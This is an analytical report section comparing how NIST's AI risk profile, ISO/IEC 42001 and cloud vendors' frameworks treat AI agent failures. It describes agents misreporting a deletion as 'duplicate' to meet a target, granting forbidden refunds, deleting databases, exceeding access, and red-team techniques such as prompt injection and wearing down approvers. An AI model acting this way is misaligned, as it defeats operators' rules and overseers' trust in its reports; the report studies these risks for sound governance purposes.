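Section 2.7 of the generative AI profile opens with a reference to "misconfigurations" but does not cover permissions. In the 2023 framework, NIST uses "human-AI configuration" for the way people and a system share the work, from fully manual to fully autonomous. "Misconfigurations" is therefore more likely to mean poor divisions of work than accounts with too much access.

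None of the profile's suggested actions is to give an AI agent only the access its task needs. An appendix mentions weak access control, but only for plug-ins, which connect a model to other software. NIST covers permissions in its cybersecurity documents. Those documents, unlike the profile alone, would give a company a reason to check the kind of role that Amazon blamed for the Kiro outage.

### What the suggested actions assume

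Most of the profile consists of 212 suggested actions, each tagged with the risks it addresses. Three of them show how an action can assume an explanation of failure.

Action MS-2.8-004 is to check through user testing that a system's instructions are adequate. It presupposes user error, but the remedy, as Reason recommended, is to improve the instructions rather than discipline the user. The insurer might discover from such testing that several clerks type "the old Hartley record" without checking how many Hartleys there are.

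Action MS-2.7-007 is red-teaming, in which testers act as adversaries. NIST suggests testing whether the system resists prompt injection and data poisoning (tampering with a model's training data), and whether criminals could use it against others. These tests all presuppose an attack. The insurer's testers would hide an instruction in an email, as in the white-text example, and see whether the agent followed it.

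Under action MS-2.5-003, organizations verify the sources and citations in a system's output before deployment and during use. The profile tags this action "confabulation," and it is based on the assumption that the model has made an error. If the insurer adapted the action, a reviewer would check the agent's stated reason for each deletion against the records and notice that the two J. Hartleys had different first names.

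Suppose the agent deletes Hartley's file to reduce its count of failing records, and enters "duplicate" as the reason. Neither clear instructions nor perfect resistance to prompt injection would prevent this. Checking the stated reason could catch it, because the reviewer would find no second record. But the action's tag would lead the insurer to classify the failure as a false statement and work on accuracy. To find the actual cause, the insurer would have to give the agent a target it cannot reach honestly and see what the agent does.

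Three other suggested actions come closer to model misbehaviour. In GV-1.3-003, NIST asks organisations to draw up a test plan before they develop highly capable models, and to use it to evaluate periodically whether the model "may misuse" weapons information or hacking capabilities. Read literally, this means misuse by the model itself, but NIST tags the action with weapons information and information security, two risks that it defines mainly by what they make easier for people. MS-2.7-001 lists "autonomous agents" among security threats, between reverse engineering and model theft, but NIST does not explain whose agents they are. In MS-4.2-003, NIST recommends methods for explaining a system's decisions in order to "verify alignment with intended purpose". A company could cite this action to support behaviour testing, but its tags are information integrity and harmful bias.

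More than 30 of the profile's 212 suggested actions mention provenance, the record of where data or content came from, while only one mentions autonomous agents. This is partly because the public working group that advised NIST limited itself to governance, content provenance, testing before deployment and the disclosure of incidents, and the actions mainly follow those topics. For example, in action MS-4.2-004, NIST recommends recording each time a person overrides the system's decision, which could be a useful early sign of misbehaviour. NIST then suggests examining whether the overrides relate to problems with content provenance.

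### What reviewers proposed

NIST had already touched on model misbehaviour in its 2021 concept paper for the framework, which mentioned the need to ensure "the alignment of ever more powerful advanced AI systems". Alignment in this sense means that a system's behaviour matches the intentions of the people who design or use it. In the finished framework, NIST instead writes of aligning people's decisions about AI with their intended aims and values.

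In September 2022, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley commented on the second draft in *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook*. They supported the advice to cease development and deployment in the most dangerous cases, and NIST kept it. They also proposed adding a question to the Playbook, the online companion that suggests practical steps, about what "unintended perverse or adverse behaviors" a system's objectives could reward. Their example was recommendation algorithms that learn to keep people on a social network by showing them extremist content. The insurer's target has the same flaw, because deleting a difficult file lowers the number of failing records as much as correcting it does.

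Neither the 2023 framework nor the 2024 profile contains this question. The researchers had intended it for the Playbook, so its absence from the framework proves little. Its absence from the profile is more notable, because that is where NIST wrote detailed actions for generative AI. NIST did accept other suggestions from the same letter, some word for word. It added "abuse or misuse" to a passage on security and made clear that a system should be shown to be safe before deployment.

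Four of the Berkeley researchers made a related proposal in a longer paper, *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022). The paper listed alignment among its ideas for later versions of the framework, which would characterise and measure how well a system's behaviour matches its designers' goals. For the first version, the researchers wanted guidance that was clear, affordable and based on citable practice, and that an automated test or an auditor could check. In 2022, then, even people who wanted NIST to address alignment had no finished method to offer.

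JD Supra's *NIST Updates AI RMF as Mandated by the White House Executive Order* quotes the definition of human-AI configuration in NIST's April 2024 draft profile, which included "misalignment or mis-specification of goals" and "deceptive or obfuscating behaviors by AI systems". The final definition, three months later, omitted both phrases and kept only the ways people respond to a system: attributing human qualities to it, rejecting it, trusting it too much or becoming attached to it.

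During the consultation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of AI that is smarter than people, had asked for the opposite change. Its *Comments on NIST AI 600-1, AI RMF* (2024) recommended making misalignment a risk category of its own, arguing that such risks can arise without any human interaction and need their own measurements and precautions. MIRI also wrote that these risks are "not due to an AI system's lack of capabilities", which is close to the distinction between model misbehaviour and model error. More capability would help an agent that confuses twins, but it could also make an agent better at finding forbidden ways to reach its target.

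NIST did not add the category, but it seems to have used parts of the letter. MIRI proposed regular reviews of safety guardrails, especially when a system operates in "novel circumstances", and systems that warn when someone uses a model in a new domain. The final profile includes both proposals in almost the same words. NIST also included protocols for deactivating systems when necessary, but left out MIRI's point that a company may have strong economic or social incentives not to deactivate them.

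MIRI wanted organisations to evaluate a system "for its ability to circumvent security and safety measures". Action MS-2.6-007 in the final profile is to evaluate the system's "vulnerabilities to possible circumvention of safety measures". This wording shifts the concern from the system getting around its safeguards to somebody else exploiting its weaknesses to do so, and the test that follows is a search for jailbreaks. NIST also left out MIRI's suggestion that red teams should test as if the system itself were working against its safeguards.

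### The need for evidence

NIST gives no specific reason in the profile for dropping misalignment. Its stated general rule is that the profile covers risks with "an existing empirical evidence base" at the time of writing and does not consider "speculative risks" that might arise in more advanced future systems.

There is a good case for this rule. Every entry in a framework takes up its users' time, and a small company that spends a week on a hypothetical danger has less time for biased hiring tools or invented legal citations. Without evidence, a risk manager can only guess how likely a risk is. Agents were also less common in companies in mid-2024 than they are now. MIRI conceded that the AI systems of the time lacked many of the capabilities that would make misalignment a serious risk, and that such risks "may seem speculative". NIST said it would add risks in future revisions as evidence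 for them emerged.

But NIST did not apply the rule evenly. The first risk on its list is help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. NIST reports that recent research had found language models to be of minimal help beyond an ordinary search engine, and that some of the capabilities it describes were "beyond the reach" of existing tools. It included the risk anyway and recommended monitoring it. The sensible reason is that a risk can deserve an entry on weak evidence of its likelihood if the harm would be great enough. That argument applies to misbehaving agents as much as to weapons. If the insurer thinks there is only a 0.1 percent chance per year of an agent destroying its whole customer database, at a cost of $10 million, that entry scores $10,000, five times the score of a single lost file.

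The rule also treats all model misbehaviour alike, though some forms are much less speculative than others. MIRI's letter warned of systems that secretly copy themselves to other computers or sabotage security to avoid oversight. In 2024 NIST could reasonably regard those as dangers of future systems. But the letter also described sycophancy, in which a model tells users what it expects them to want to hear, as a behaviour of existing models. NIST's own reference list includes a survey of examples of AI deception. A company that doubts the more dramatic possibilities may still want to know whether its agent will break a rule to meet a target.

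A year after the profile appeared, Replit's agent ignored a code freeze. The incident is the kind of evidence NIST said it was waiting for, though one well-documented case doesn't establish how often agents do such things. US guidance from October 2026 goes further than the profile by treating an AI system as a possible source of an incident.

### The revision

According to a notice now above the online version of NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the agency is revising the 2023 framework because the White House, in its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, told it to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The notice gives no completion date.

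These instructions concern subject matter, not the causes of failure. In the 2023 framework, the clearest target is the Govern category on prioritising workforce diversity, equity and inclusion. The profile's entries on information integrity and environmental impacts relate to the other two subjects, but the notice mentions only the framework. The notice doesn't mention agents or model misbehaviour, although NIST could add them while revising the text. NIST had already planned a formal review with the AI community by 2028, separately from the White House's order.

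## ISO/IEC 42001: certifying the organisation, not the model

NIST's framework is guidance without certification. A company that wants a certificate to show its customers can turn to ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in December 2023. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) describes it as the first international standard to set requirements for an AI management system. A certificate attests that a company has AI policies, people responsible for AI, risk assessments, records and a routine for improving all of these, but not that any particular AI system behaves well.

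### What a management-system standard is

A product standard sets requirements for a product, such as a motorcycle helmet, which a laboratory tests before sale by dropping samples onto an anvil and measuring the shock. A management-system standard sets requirements for how an organisation runs itself. The familiar one in computing is ISO/IEC 27001, for information security. A company with that certificate has listed the threats to its information, chosen safeguards, put people in charge of them and set up regular checks. It may still be hacked. The auditor has confirmed that the company looks for weaknesses and deals with the ones it finds, but has not tried to break in. Many customers evidently find this useful, since Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) counts 96,709 ISO/IEC 27001 certificates covering 179,877 sites.

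Danish Standards' *ISO/IEC 42001* explains that companies set up policies and procedures through a repeating cycle called Plan-Do-Check-Act, "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications". They plan safeguards, carry them out, check the results and act on what they find.

### The clauses and the control list

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001* (2024) reproduces the international text unchanged. The requirements are in clauses 4 to 10, which have the same numbers and titles as in ISO/IEC 27001, so a company already certified to that standard can reuse much of its paperwork.

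Suppose an online furniture shop buys a customer-service agent from a software vendor. The agent answers questions and can issue refunds, but the shop has instructed it to refuse refunds more than 30 days after delivery. To become certified, the shop would work through the clauses roughly as follows:

- **Context (4).** The shop decides which of its AI systems the management system will cover, and what its own role is. Here it is the customer of an AI provider.
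- **Leadership (5).** Top management adopts an AI policy and assigns responsibilities.
- **Planning (6).** The shop sets criteria for acceptable risk, assesses its risks and chooses controls. It also assesses what the agent's intended use and "foreseeable misuse" could do to individuals and society.
- **Support (7).** It provides money and competent staff, and keeps its documents in order.
- **Operation (8).** It puts the controls into practice and monitors whether they work.
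- **Performance evaluation (9).** It decides what to measure and how, audits itself, and reports the results to top management.
- **Improvement (10).** When something goes wrong, it corrects the problem, determines the causes, looks for similar problems elsewhere and checks that the correction worked.

Clause 6 requires a company to compare its controls with those in Annex A, to make sure it has not omitted a necessary one. The annex has 38 controls in nine groups, which cover policies, internal organisation, resources, impact assessments, the AI system's life cycle, data, information for users and others, use of the system, and relations with suppliers and customers. Twenty-five of the 38 require the company to document something. None of them uses the word "test", though control A.6.2.4 requires the company to define and document "verification and validation measures", meaning ways to check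 that a system meets its specification and suits its purpose.

A company does not have to use all 38 controls. It writes a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it needs and justifies each inclusion or exclusion. It can leave out a control because its risk assessment found it unnecessary. A risk that the shop overlooked will therefore have no control, and the statement of applicability will still be consistent with the assessment. The AI Standards Hub, a British initiative that promotes standards for AI, reports that early adopters struggle to identify their risks, partly because AI changes quickly and partly because they cannot see how the systems work.

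No control in Annex A limits what an AI system can access or change. For security, the standard refers companies to ISO/IEC 27001, so the kind of access role that Amazon blamed for the Kiro outage would come up in a different audit, if at all. The implementation guidance in Annex B names some attacks specific to AI: tampering with training data, copying a model, and reconstructing its training data from its answers. It does not name prompt injection, although the list is open-ended.

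### Where Annex C locates risk

Annex C lists seven possible sources of risk. The list is optional for companies and explicitly not exhaustive. The table matches each source to the closest of the five explanations of failure.

| Source of risk | What the annex describes | Closest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity of environment | Uncertain performance where the range of situations is broad, as in autonomous driving | Model error |
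| Lack of transparency and explainability | The company cannot give people appropriate information | None, though it makes any cause harder to find |
| Level of automation | Effects on safety, fairness or security | Misconfiguration or user error |
| Machine learning | Poor data, or data that someone has tampered with | Model error or attack |
| System hardware | Defective components, or trouble moving a model between systems | None, because the equipment is at fault |
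| System life cycle | Flawed design, inadequate deployment, lack of maintenance | Misconfiguration, in a loose sense |
| Technology readiness | Unknown limits of new technology, and complacency about mature technology | Model error or user error |

None of the seven covers a model acting against its instructions. The last comes closest, because a tendency to break rules could count as an unknown limit of a new technology. But the shop would have to think of that tendency first, and nothing in the annex prompts it to.

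Annex C also lists eleven objectives. Its note on accountability says that people used to be accountable for their actions, and that these actions "can now be supported by or based on" the use of AI. This suggests the drafters had in mind AI that helps a person act. The description doesn't fit a refund that the shop's agent issues at three in the morning without any employee acting.

The standard's introduction mentions AI systems that keep learning and so "change their behaviour during use", but that warning is about new data. The shop's agent could break the refund rule on its first day, without having changed.

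A companion document, ISO/IEC 23894, also dates from 2023. ANSI's *ISO/IEC 23894:2023* describes it as guidance for use with ISO's general guideline on risk management, and lists the same seven risk sources. The annex to ISO/IEC 23894 describes them in more detail, which makes some of them easier to sort. Under level of automation, it warns that a system may hand over to someone who has too little time or attention, the gap Elish found in the certification of autopilots. Under life cycle, it warns of an "inadequate deployment configuration", but its examples are shortages of memory, computing power and network capacity, not excessive permissions. It also warns that a company may make a system worse by releasing an update without proper checks, which matters to a shop whose vendor can replace the model at any time. Again, none of the seven describes a system that breaks a rule it was given.

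### What the auditor looks at

Certifiers are private companies or institutes, and other bodies check them. The Dutch accreditation council recognised the British Standards Institution as a certifier for ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2024 (BSI, 2024). The US accreditor ANAB opened its programme in January 2024, and ANSI later counted 15 certifiers that had applied or were already accredited. In July 2025 ISO and the IEC added ISO/IEC 42006, which sets extra requirements for bodies that audit AI management systems (ISO, 2025). BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) points to a need for specific competence criteria in a new market. Before ISO/IEC 42006, certifiers worked only under the general rules for auditing management systems.

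Under those general rules, the first audit has two stages. The auditor first reads the shop's documents, including the scope, the risk assessment and the statement of applicability, and judges whether the shop is ready for the second stage. The auditor then interviews staff and checks that they do what the documents describe. Dhiman notes that a certificate typically lasts three years, with a surveillance audit every year.

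Auditors work from samples. If the organisation has ten AI systems, the auditor might pick the customer-service agent and look in the files for its entry in the risk assessment, its owner's name and the signature approving its deployment. For the control on verification and validation, the auditor would ask for the test plan, the pass mark and a dated report of the results. For the control on event logs, the auditor may only need to open a few days' logs to see that they exist. To check clause 10, the auditor might choose two past incidents and see whether staff recorded a cause and a correction.

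A missing test report would be a nonconformity, the auditors' term for an unfulfilled requirement. An auditor would find it harder to object to an easy test, because the shop sets its own criteria. But clause 9.1 requires methods that "ensure valid results", so a demanding auditor could ask why the shop believes its test is good.

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for the organisation, and the auditor collects evidence of whether it meets them. The auditor does not normally test the model, but might watch an employee run a test or ask for a demonstration. The standard does not require the auditor to pose as an angry customer and demand a refund. A few attempts would not settle much anyway, since an agent that wrongly gives in to 15 percent of such customers has about a one-in-five chance of refusing ten in a row.

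### A certified shop with a generous agent

Suppose the furniture shop passes its audit. Its agent handles 10,000 conversations a month, and in 400 of them a customer asks for a refund after the 30-day limit. The agent grants 60 of these, at an average of £80, which costs the shop £4,800 a month. In a typical case, the agent notes that delivery was 47 days ago and the limit is 30. The customer complains twice, and the agent issues the refund. This is model misbehaviour, because the agent had both the rule and the date.

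The shop can nevertheless satisfy the auditor on control after control.

| Control | What the auditor sees | Why the refunds go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation (A.6.2.4) | The agent handled 194 of 200 sample conversations correctly, and the pass mark was 95 percent | Only about eight of the 200 involved a late refund, and the agent would have failed about one of those |
| Operation and monitoring (A.6.2.6) | The agent resolves 92 percent of conversations, against a target of 85 percent | Each improper refund counts as a resolved conversation |
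| Event logs (A.6.2.8) | Complete logs for the whole year | Nobody has compared them with the rule |
| External reporting (A.8.3) | A complaints form, with prompt replies | Customers do not complain about refunds they were not owed |
| Intended use (A.9.4) | The agent does the work described in the vendor's manual | Handling refunds is what the shop bought it for |
| Suppliers (A.10.3) | A completed questionnaire and the vendor's own certificate | The certificate concerns how the vendor manages AI |

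The second row is the most awkward for the standard, whose guidance on monitoring gives "success rates in resolving problems" as an example of a performance measure. On that measure, the shop's agent looks better the more refunds it gives.

Whether the shop has met every requirement depends on how it worded its risk assessment. Clause 8.1 requires a company to monitor whether its controls are effective. If the shop listed "agent grants late refunds" as a risk and treated the instruction to the agent as the control, it has to check that the instruction works, and an auditor could object that it hasn't checked. An identical shop with an identical agent would pass if its assessment said only "agent gives customers wrong information", because it would have no refund control to monitor.

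By matching the refund log with the delivery dates, both already in the shop's files, an employee could find the 60 improper payments for each month, probably in an afternoon. Certification deserves some credit for this, because the control on event logs requires logging at least while a system is in use, and a shop without such a rule might have no log to check.

After the discovery, clause 10 requires the shop to determine the causes, but it leaves the shop to choose which possible causes to consider. The manager may decide that the instruction was unclear and rewrite it. A better remedy is to have the refund software reject any payment after 30 days, whatever the agent requests. That prevents late refunds, but the agent may be just as easily talked out of the rule against giving one customer another's address. Clause 10 also requires the shop to ask whether similar failures exist or could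 occur. To answer that properly, the shop would need behaviour tests in which customers try to talk the agent out of each of its rules. Annex B adds that the company should require a supplier to take corrective action when its system does not perform as intended, so the shop should tell the vendor about the results.

The shop would probably keep its certificate. Auditors expect things to go wrong, and at the next surveillance audit they would look for a record of the cause and the correction.

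### Who holds the certificates

No reliable count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates exists. ISO's yearly survey is the usual source for such figures, but the standard is not among the 16 in Global STD's summary of the 2024 edition. Some holders have announced their certificates. AWS says it was the first major cloud provider to announce accredited certification, in November 2024. IQ-EQ (2025), which provides services to investment funds, added the certificate to those it held for information security and IT services. Genesys, which sells customer-service software, presents its certificate in *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*. KPMG Canada (2026) said that going through certification had given it practical experience to share with clients. Companies that sell AI, or advice about it, have the most reason to announce a certificate, so these examples are weak evidence of how common certificates are among ordinary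 deployers.

A certificate also has a defined scope. The one AWS announced covered four services: Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe. Its first surveillance audit, in November 2025, produced no findings. The outage involving Kiro came about a month later, which does not contradict the audit result because Kiro was not one of the four services.

A certificate also does not show that a company complies with the EU's AI Act. Dhiman warns against treating the two as interchangeable, because the law regulates particular systems according to their purpose. Europe's standards bodies nonetheless approved the standard in March 2026 "without any modification", according to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, so European companies are now working with wording from 2023, when few firms had AI agents that could issue refunds.

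### Whether the standard should ask for behaviour tests

Critics can point to the furniture shop, where the agent breaks the rules but the auditor has examined only the files, which are in good order. Michael Power made this argument about auditing in general in the 1990s. Dhiman makes a milder version of it for AI, noting that the standard governs an organisation's processes and leaves others to define which risks are unacceptable. Dhiman also sees a widening gap between agentic AI and all three main schemes (ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework and the AI Act).

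Certifiers are more confident. Bureau Veritas' *ISO 42001:2023* promises "fewer operational incidents" and lists access control and robust testing against adversarial inputs among the safeguards that certification puts into operation. Neither is among the standard's 38 controls, though a company may add them. Certification may reduce incidents, but proving it would require comparing certified and uncertified companies, and that comparison could mislead because careful companies are probably more likely to seek certification.

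A serious reply to the critics is that the standard covers organisations of any size that provide or use AI, including hospitals that read X-rays by computer and farms that sort fruit, and no single test would suit them all. The standard "avoids specific guidance on management processes" and leaves companies to combine it with other standards and their own experience. Annex B's example of a measure is the F1 score, which combines the share of a system's alarms that were right with the share of real cases it caught. This is sensible for detecting fraud but of little use for an agent arguing with a customer. Oracle adds that companies need a management system precisely because the outputs of agents and generative models "can't always be guaranteed in advance".

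The reply is a good reason not to prescribe test methods or pass marks, but a weaker one for leaving the subject out altogether. Clause 4.1 already obliges every certified organisation to decide whether climate change is a relevant issue, and many will answer no. The standard could as easily oblige them to decide whether any of their AI systems might act against its instructions, and to record how they know. Annex A also has five controls on data, which are of limited use to a company that buys a finished agent, and such a company can exclude those that don't apply if it explains why. Some official advice already comes close to this. Callaghan Innovation's *Managing AI risks*, a New Zealand government fact sheet on the standard, lists being "difficult to control or predict" among its criteria for high-risk systems.

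Certification could cover the AI system as well as the company. ISO/IEC 17065 sets out rules for bodies that certify products. A product certification scheme could test every customer-service agent on the same set of difficult customers and publish how often each agent gave in to them. But the vendor may update an agent the following week, so the results might no longer apply.

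## Cloud and model vendors: dividing responsibility with the customer

The vendor that sold the furniture shop its refund agent probably rented the underlying model from a developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI and ran everything on a cloud provider's computers. If the agent pays a refund it should have refused, up to four companies could share the responsibility. Cloud providers try to settle who is responsible in advance by publishing charts that divide the duties. They adapted the charts from an older arrangement for computer security that fits AI models less well.

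### Shared responsibility before AI

Under the shared responsibility model, a cloud provider secures the infrastructure it rents out, and the customer secures what it builds and configures there. Microsoft's *Shared responsibility in the cloud* explains that a company with its own data centre is responsible for everything in it, and that some of those duties pass to the provider when the company moves to the cloud, depending on the service. A company that rents bare virtual servers (infrastructure as a service, or IaaS) has to update the operating system itself. If it rents a ready-made environment for running its own programs (platform as a service, or PaaS), the provider does that. If it uses finished software such as web-based email (software as a service, or SaaS), it mainly looks after its accounts and data.

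Suppose the insurer keeps its customer files in rented cloud storage. The provider is responsible if a thief carries disks out of the data centre, and the insurer is responsible if an employee makes the files public and strangers download them. The two causes are easy to separate because the disks work the same way whatever the insurer stores on them.

A language model's behaviour depends both on how the developer trained it and on the customer's instructions, documents and tools.

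### Microsoft's three layers

Microsoft divides an AI service into a platform that runs the model, an application built around the model, and people's use of it. The table simplifies Microsoft's chart.

| Layer | Tasks | Customer runs its own model on Azure (IaaS) | Customer builds on Azure's AI services (PaaS) | Customer uses Copilot (SaaS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI usage | User training, identity and access, data security and governance | Customer | Customer | Mostly customer |
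| AI application | Plug-ins, design, infrastructure, safety systems | Customer | Customer | Microsoft |
| AI platform | Model safety, accountability, tuning, design, training data governance | Customer | Microsoft | Microsoft |

Microsoft accepts responsibility for "model safety" when it supplies the model, but it describes that duty mostly as filtering. It says a safety system should block harmful instructions in the input and harmful content, such as hate, in the output. The insurer's agent's command to delete one customer record would pass such a filter because it contains nothing offensive.

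The deletion also involves all three layers. The model proposed it, a plug-in carried it out and an account with delete permission allowed it. If the insurer built the agent on Azure's AI services, the insurer is responsible for two of the three layers, and Microsoft could reasonably attribute the deletion to either. The chart has no column for the model's developer. When Microsoft rents out a model that OpenAI trained, the customer deals with Microsoft, but OpenAI knows the most about its training.

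For the usage layer, Microsoft wants more emphasis on "user behavior and accountability" because users now have more influence over a system's output. A clerk's wording does shape what an agent does far more than what a spreadsheet does, but the clerk doesn't control the result and can lose Hartley's file even after making a clear request. Microsoft's remedies are acceptable-use policies and user education. It then refers readers to five sources on "AI specific attack types", including the NIST framework, which covers much more than attacks.

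Microsoft also advises companies to start with finished products such as Copilot, because these leave the customer with the least responsibility. This is sensible advice for a small insurer without AI specialists, and it also helps Microsoft sell Copilot.

### The red team's list

In April 2025 Microsoft's AI red team published a more detailed account of how agents fail, listing 27 failure modes. According to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025), the team began with failures from its own tests, refined the list with other groups in the company, and interviewed outside agent developers.

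Most of the 27 failure modes in Bryan, Severi and colleagues' *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* are attacks or weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, but some need no attacker. Four of those begin in different ways.

| Failure mode | The red team's example | Closest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritization leading to user safety issues | An agent has the job of adding entries to a database. Storage is running out, so it deletes all the existing entries to make room. | Model misbehaviour |
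| Excessive agency | A manager asks for advice about an underperforming employee. The agent, which has access to the whole HR system, dismisses the employee. | Misconfiguration and model misbehaviour |
| Misinterpretation of instructions | A user who is discussing one record says "get rid of it", and the agent deletes the whole table. | Model error, or user error if the request was too vague |
| Hallucinations | An agent running an experiment invents a melting point that is too high, and the heat damages the equipment. | Model error |

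The database example is almost the same as the insurer's case, in which an agent deletes a file to reach its target. The red team attributes the database example to a system that puts its objective ahead of the safety of users or other systems. So the red team had named model misbehaviour three months before Replit's agent deleted a live database, but the nearest entry on the customer's chart is "model safety".

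The red team was less direct about the general problem. It defines "agent misalignment" as an agent pursuing a purpose that neither its user nor its creator wanted, and says this can result from flawed data or models as well as from attacks. But it treats misalignment as an effect of other failures, not as a failure mode. It lists misalignment as a possible effect of all six new security failures, all of which involve an attacker. For the agent that empties its own database, it lists only harm to users and loss of trust. An engineer who works through the list will therefore find misalignment presented mainly as something attackers cause.

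Bryan and colleagues say their paper also leaves out failures that agents inherit from their models, unless working as an agent adds something new. This keeps the paper to a manageable length, but a tendency to break rules under pressure may well come from the model. The paper's seven kinds of safeguard all apply to the system around the model: separate identities for agents, protected memory, fixed control over the order of steps, isolation, clear screens for users, logs and defences against prompt injection. A fixed rule that only a person can start a deletion would have saved the database, but it would not show how often the model tries to delete things.

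Microsoft's red team revised its list of failure modes in June 2026, after a year of testing agents in use. *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) adds seven. Six are attacks, including "goal hijacking", in which an outsider's instructions quietly change an agent's goal. In the seventh, an agent reveals details of its own design, which helps attackers.

This is weak evidence that attacks are the main danger. A red team's job is to attack, so its work mostly produces evidence about attacks. Cases of an agent breaking a rule during routine work, with nobody trying to trick it, are more likely to appear in a customer's records than in a red team's.

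But some of the new safeguards also help against failures that involve no attacker. Testers exploited human approval more consistently than any other weakness. They wore approvers down with repeated requests, or split a harmful action into steps that each looked harmless. Microsoft now recommends stricter approval for actions that are hard to reverse. It also recommends basing each approval request on the command the agent is about to run, not on the agent's description of it. The insurer's clerk saw the word "duplicate" because the agent had entered it. A request based on the command would have shown that the agent was about to permanently delete one customer's file. The clerk would still have had to look for a second record, but without the agent's assurance that there was one.

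### What Microsoft tells customers in 2026

Microsoft's recent advice gives customers more to do than the chart does. According to InfoQ's *Microsoft Moves AI Governance from Policy to Runtime Enforcement* (2026), Microsoft now wants policies connected to checks that run while an agent works. Microsoft's *The Governance Layer Every Enterprise AI Agent Needs* (November 2026) organises this around four questions: what principles an agent must obey, what knowledge it may use and trust, which model should handle each request, and whether the customer can audit what the agent did.

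Microsoft addresses the question of principles with a product called Guardrails. A customer chooses a risk, such as the release of personal data, and decides where to check for it: the user's request, the agent's proposed action, the information a tool returns, or the final answer. In Microsoft's example, a person tells an HR agent to ignore company policy and look up a colleague's salary.

In that example the danger comes from the user. The check on proposed actions could also stop an agent that went wrong without any prompting, but only if the customer had anticipated that risk. A guardrail set up to detect salary requests won't catch the deletion of an insurance file. Microsoft tells customers to test a guardrail with normal and hostile prompts. This shows whether the guardrail works, but a company needs a separate test to learn what the agent would do without it.

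Microsoft's *Your Agents Are Running. But Are They Safe and Compliant?*, from the same month, comes closer to the furniture shop's problem. It opens with the point that an agent "can perform perfectly and still violate your organization's policies". Microsoft's new compliance screen shows whether agents use approved models and tools and have the required protections. The shop's agent could pass all these checks while granting one late refund in seven. Another feature, Safety Rubric Evaluators, would be more useful because it measures an agent against a written specification before and after release. If the shop included the 30-day limit in the specification, the evaluation could reveal the late refunds.

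In December 2025 Microsoft also announced that it would extend its insider-risk software to AI agents. According to *Insider risk management for risky agents* (2025), the software will detect risky activity by agents built with several Microsoft products. This control applies to the agent's own conduct, whatever caused it.

### Google's "rogue actions"

Google introduced its Secure AI Framework in 2023 as a public version of the one it uses internally. Its risk map shows who can reduce each risk. Unlike Microsoft's chart, it separates "model creators", who develop models, from "model consumers", who build products with them.

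The main entry for agents is "rogue actions". *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) lists these as one of two key risks, along with disclosure of sensitive data. Google's *Focus on Agents* defines them as unintended actions by an agent, "whether accidental or malicious". Malicious ones result from attacks such as prompt injection. Google says the accidental kind is "sometimes known as misalignment" and can come from mistakes in planning, reasoning or sensing the environment. In its example, an agent emails the wrong Mike and so shares private information.

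Google therefore uses the word that Microsoft's chart omits, but its example is a model error. It gives no example of misbehaviour, such as an agent that knows the correct Mike has no right to a document but sends it to him anyway to finish a task. Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment* uses a broader definition, an operation "not aligned with the user's intent", which would cover both error and misbehaviour. But its question about whether the customer has tested the agent is about prompt injection.

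Google says both the creators and the consumers of models can reduce the risk of sensitive data disclosure, but it names only consumers for rogue actions. This is strange because Google also says accidental rogue actions can start in planning and reasoning. The model does that work, and its creator can change how it plans and reasons through training.

One explanation is that Google was thinking of its recommended controls, not of blame. It recommends asking the user to approve any action that changes data, giving the agent the least access it needs, and keeping records of what the agent does. All three controls belong in the software that the customer builds. Google also trains models itself, so it knows that training matters. Even so, a risk manager who consults the map after an agent deletes the wrong file will find only their own company in that column.

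Google Cloud gives customers more specific advice on access. It warns them not to run agents under accounts with broad permissions, and tells them to pass the actual user's identity and permissions to every tool the agent uses. This works well for a bank's chatbot, because a customer who can see only one account cannot use the agent to see another. It works less well when the user's own access is broad. Kiro, for example, held an engineer's role that was broad enough to let it delete an environment. In such cases, Google's general rule that an agent's access should adapt to each task is safer but harder to implement.

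### AWS's scopes for agents

AWS's *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, published in November 2025, sorts agents by how much they can do and how freely they can do it. AWS uses "agency" for the actions a system has permission to take, and "autonomy" for how far it can act without a person. Its running example is an agent that arranges meetings:

- **Scope 1, no agency.** The agent finds free times in two people's calendars, and a person sends the invitation.
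- **Scope 2, prescribed agency.** The agent proposes a time and sends the invitation once a person approves.
- **Scope 3, supervised agency.** A person asks for a meeting, and the agent picks the time and books it.
- **Scope 4, full agency.** The agent notices from the notes of a video call that six people agreed to meet on Friday, and books the meeting without anyone asking.

The safeguards become stricter with each scope in six areas, including identity, data, logging and limits on action. The organisation that deploys the agent is responsible for all of them.

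AWS addresses model misbehaviour more directly than Microsoft's chart or Google's map. It warns that agents may exceed their limits when they "misinterpret objectives", as well as when they follow an attacker's instructions. For Scope 3, it recommends recording normal behaviour for comparison and regularly checking that the agent still follows its original objectives. Kiro belongs in Scope 3 if Amazon's engineers let it work unattended as the Financial Times reported. For Scope 4, AWS recommends systematic alignment testing and safeguards to stop an agent from disabling human oversight. These measures are forms of behaviour testing or require it.

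AWS gives these duties to companies that may be unable to carry them out. For Scope 4 it recommends, among other things, reward modelling, in which developers train one model to score another's behaviour and then use the scores to train the second model. The furniture shop rents its agent and does not train models. It could test the agent, but if the results were bad it could only add restrictions, complain to the vendor or switch to another agent.

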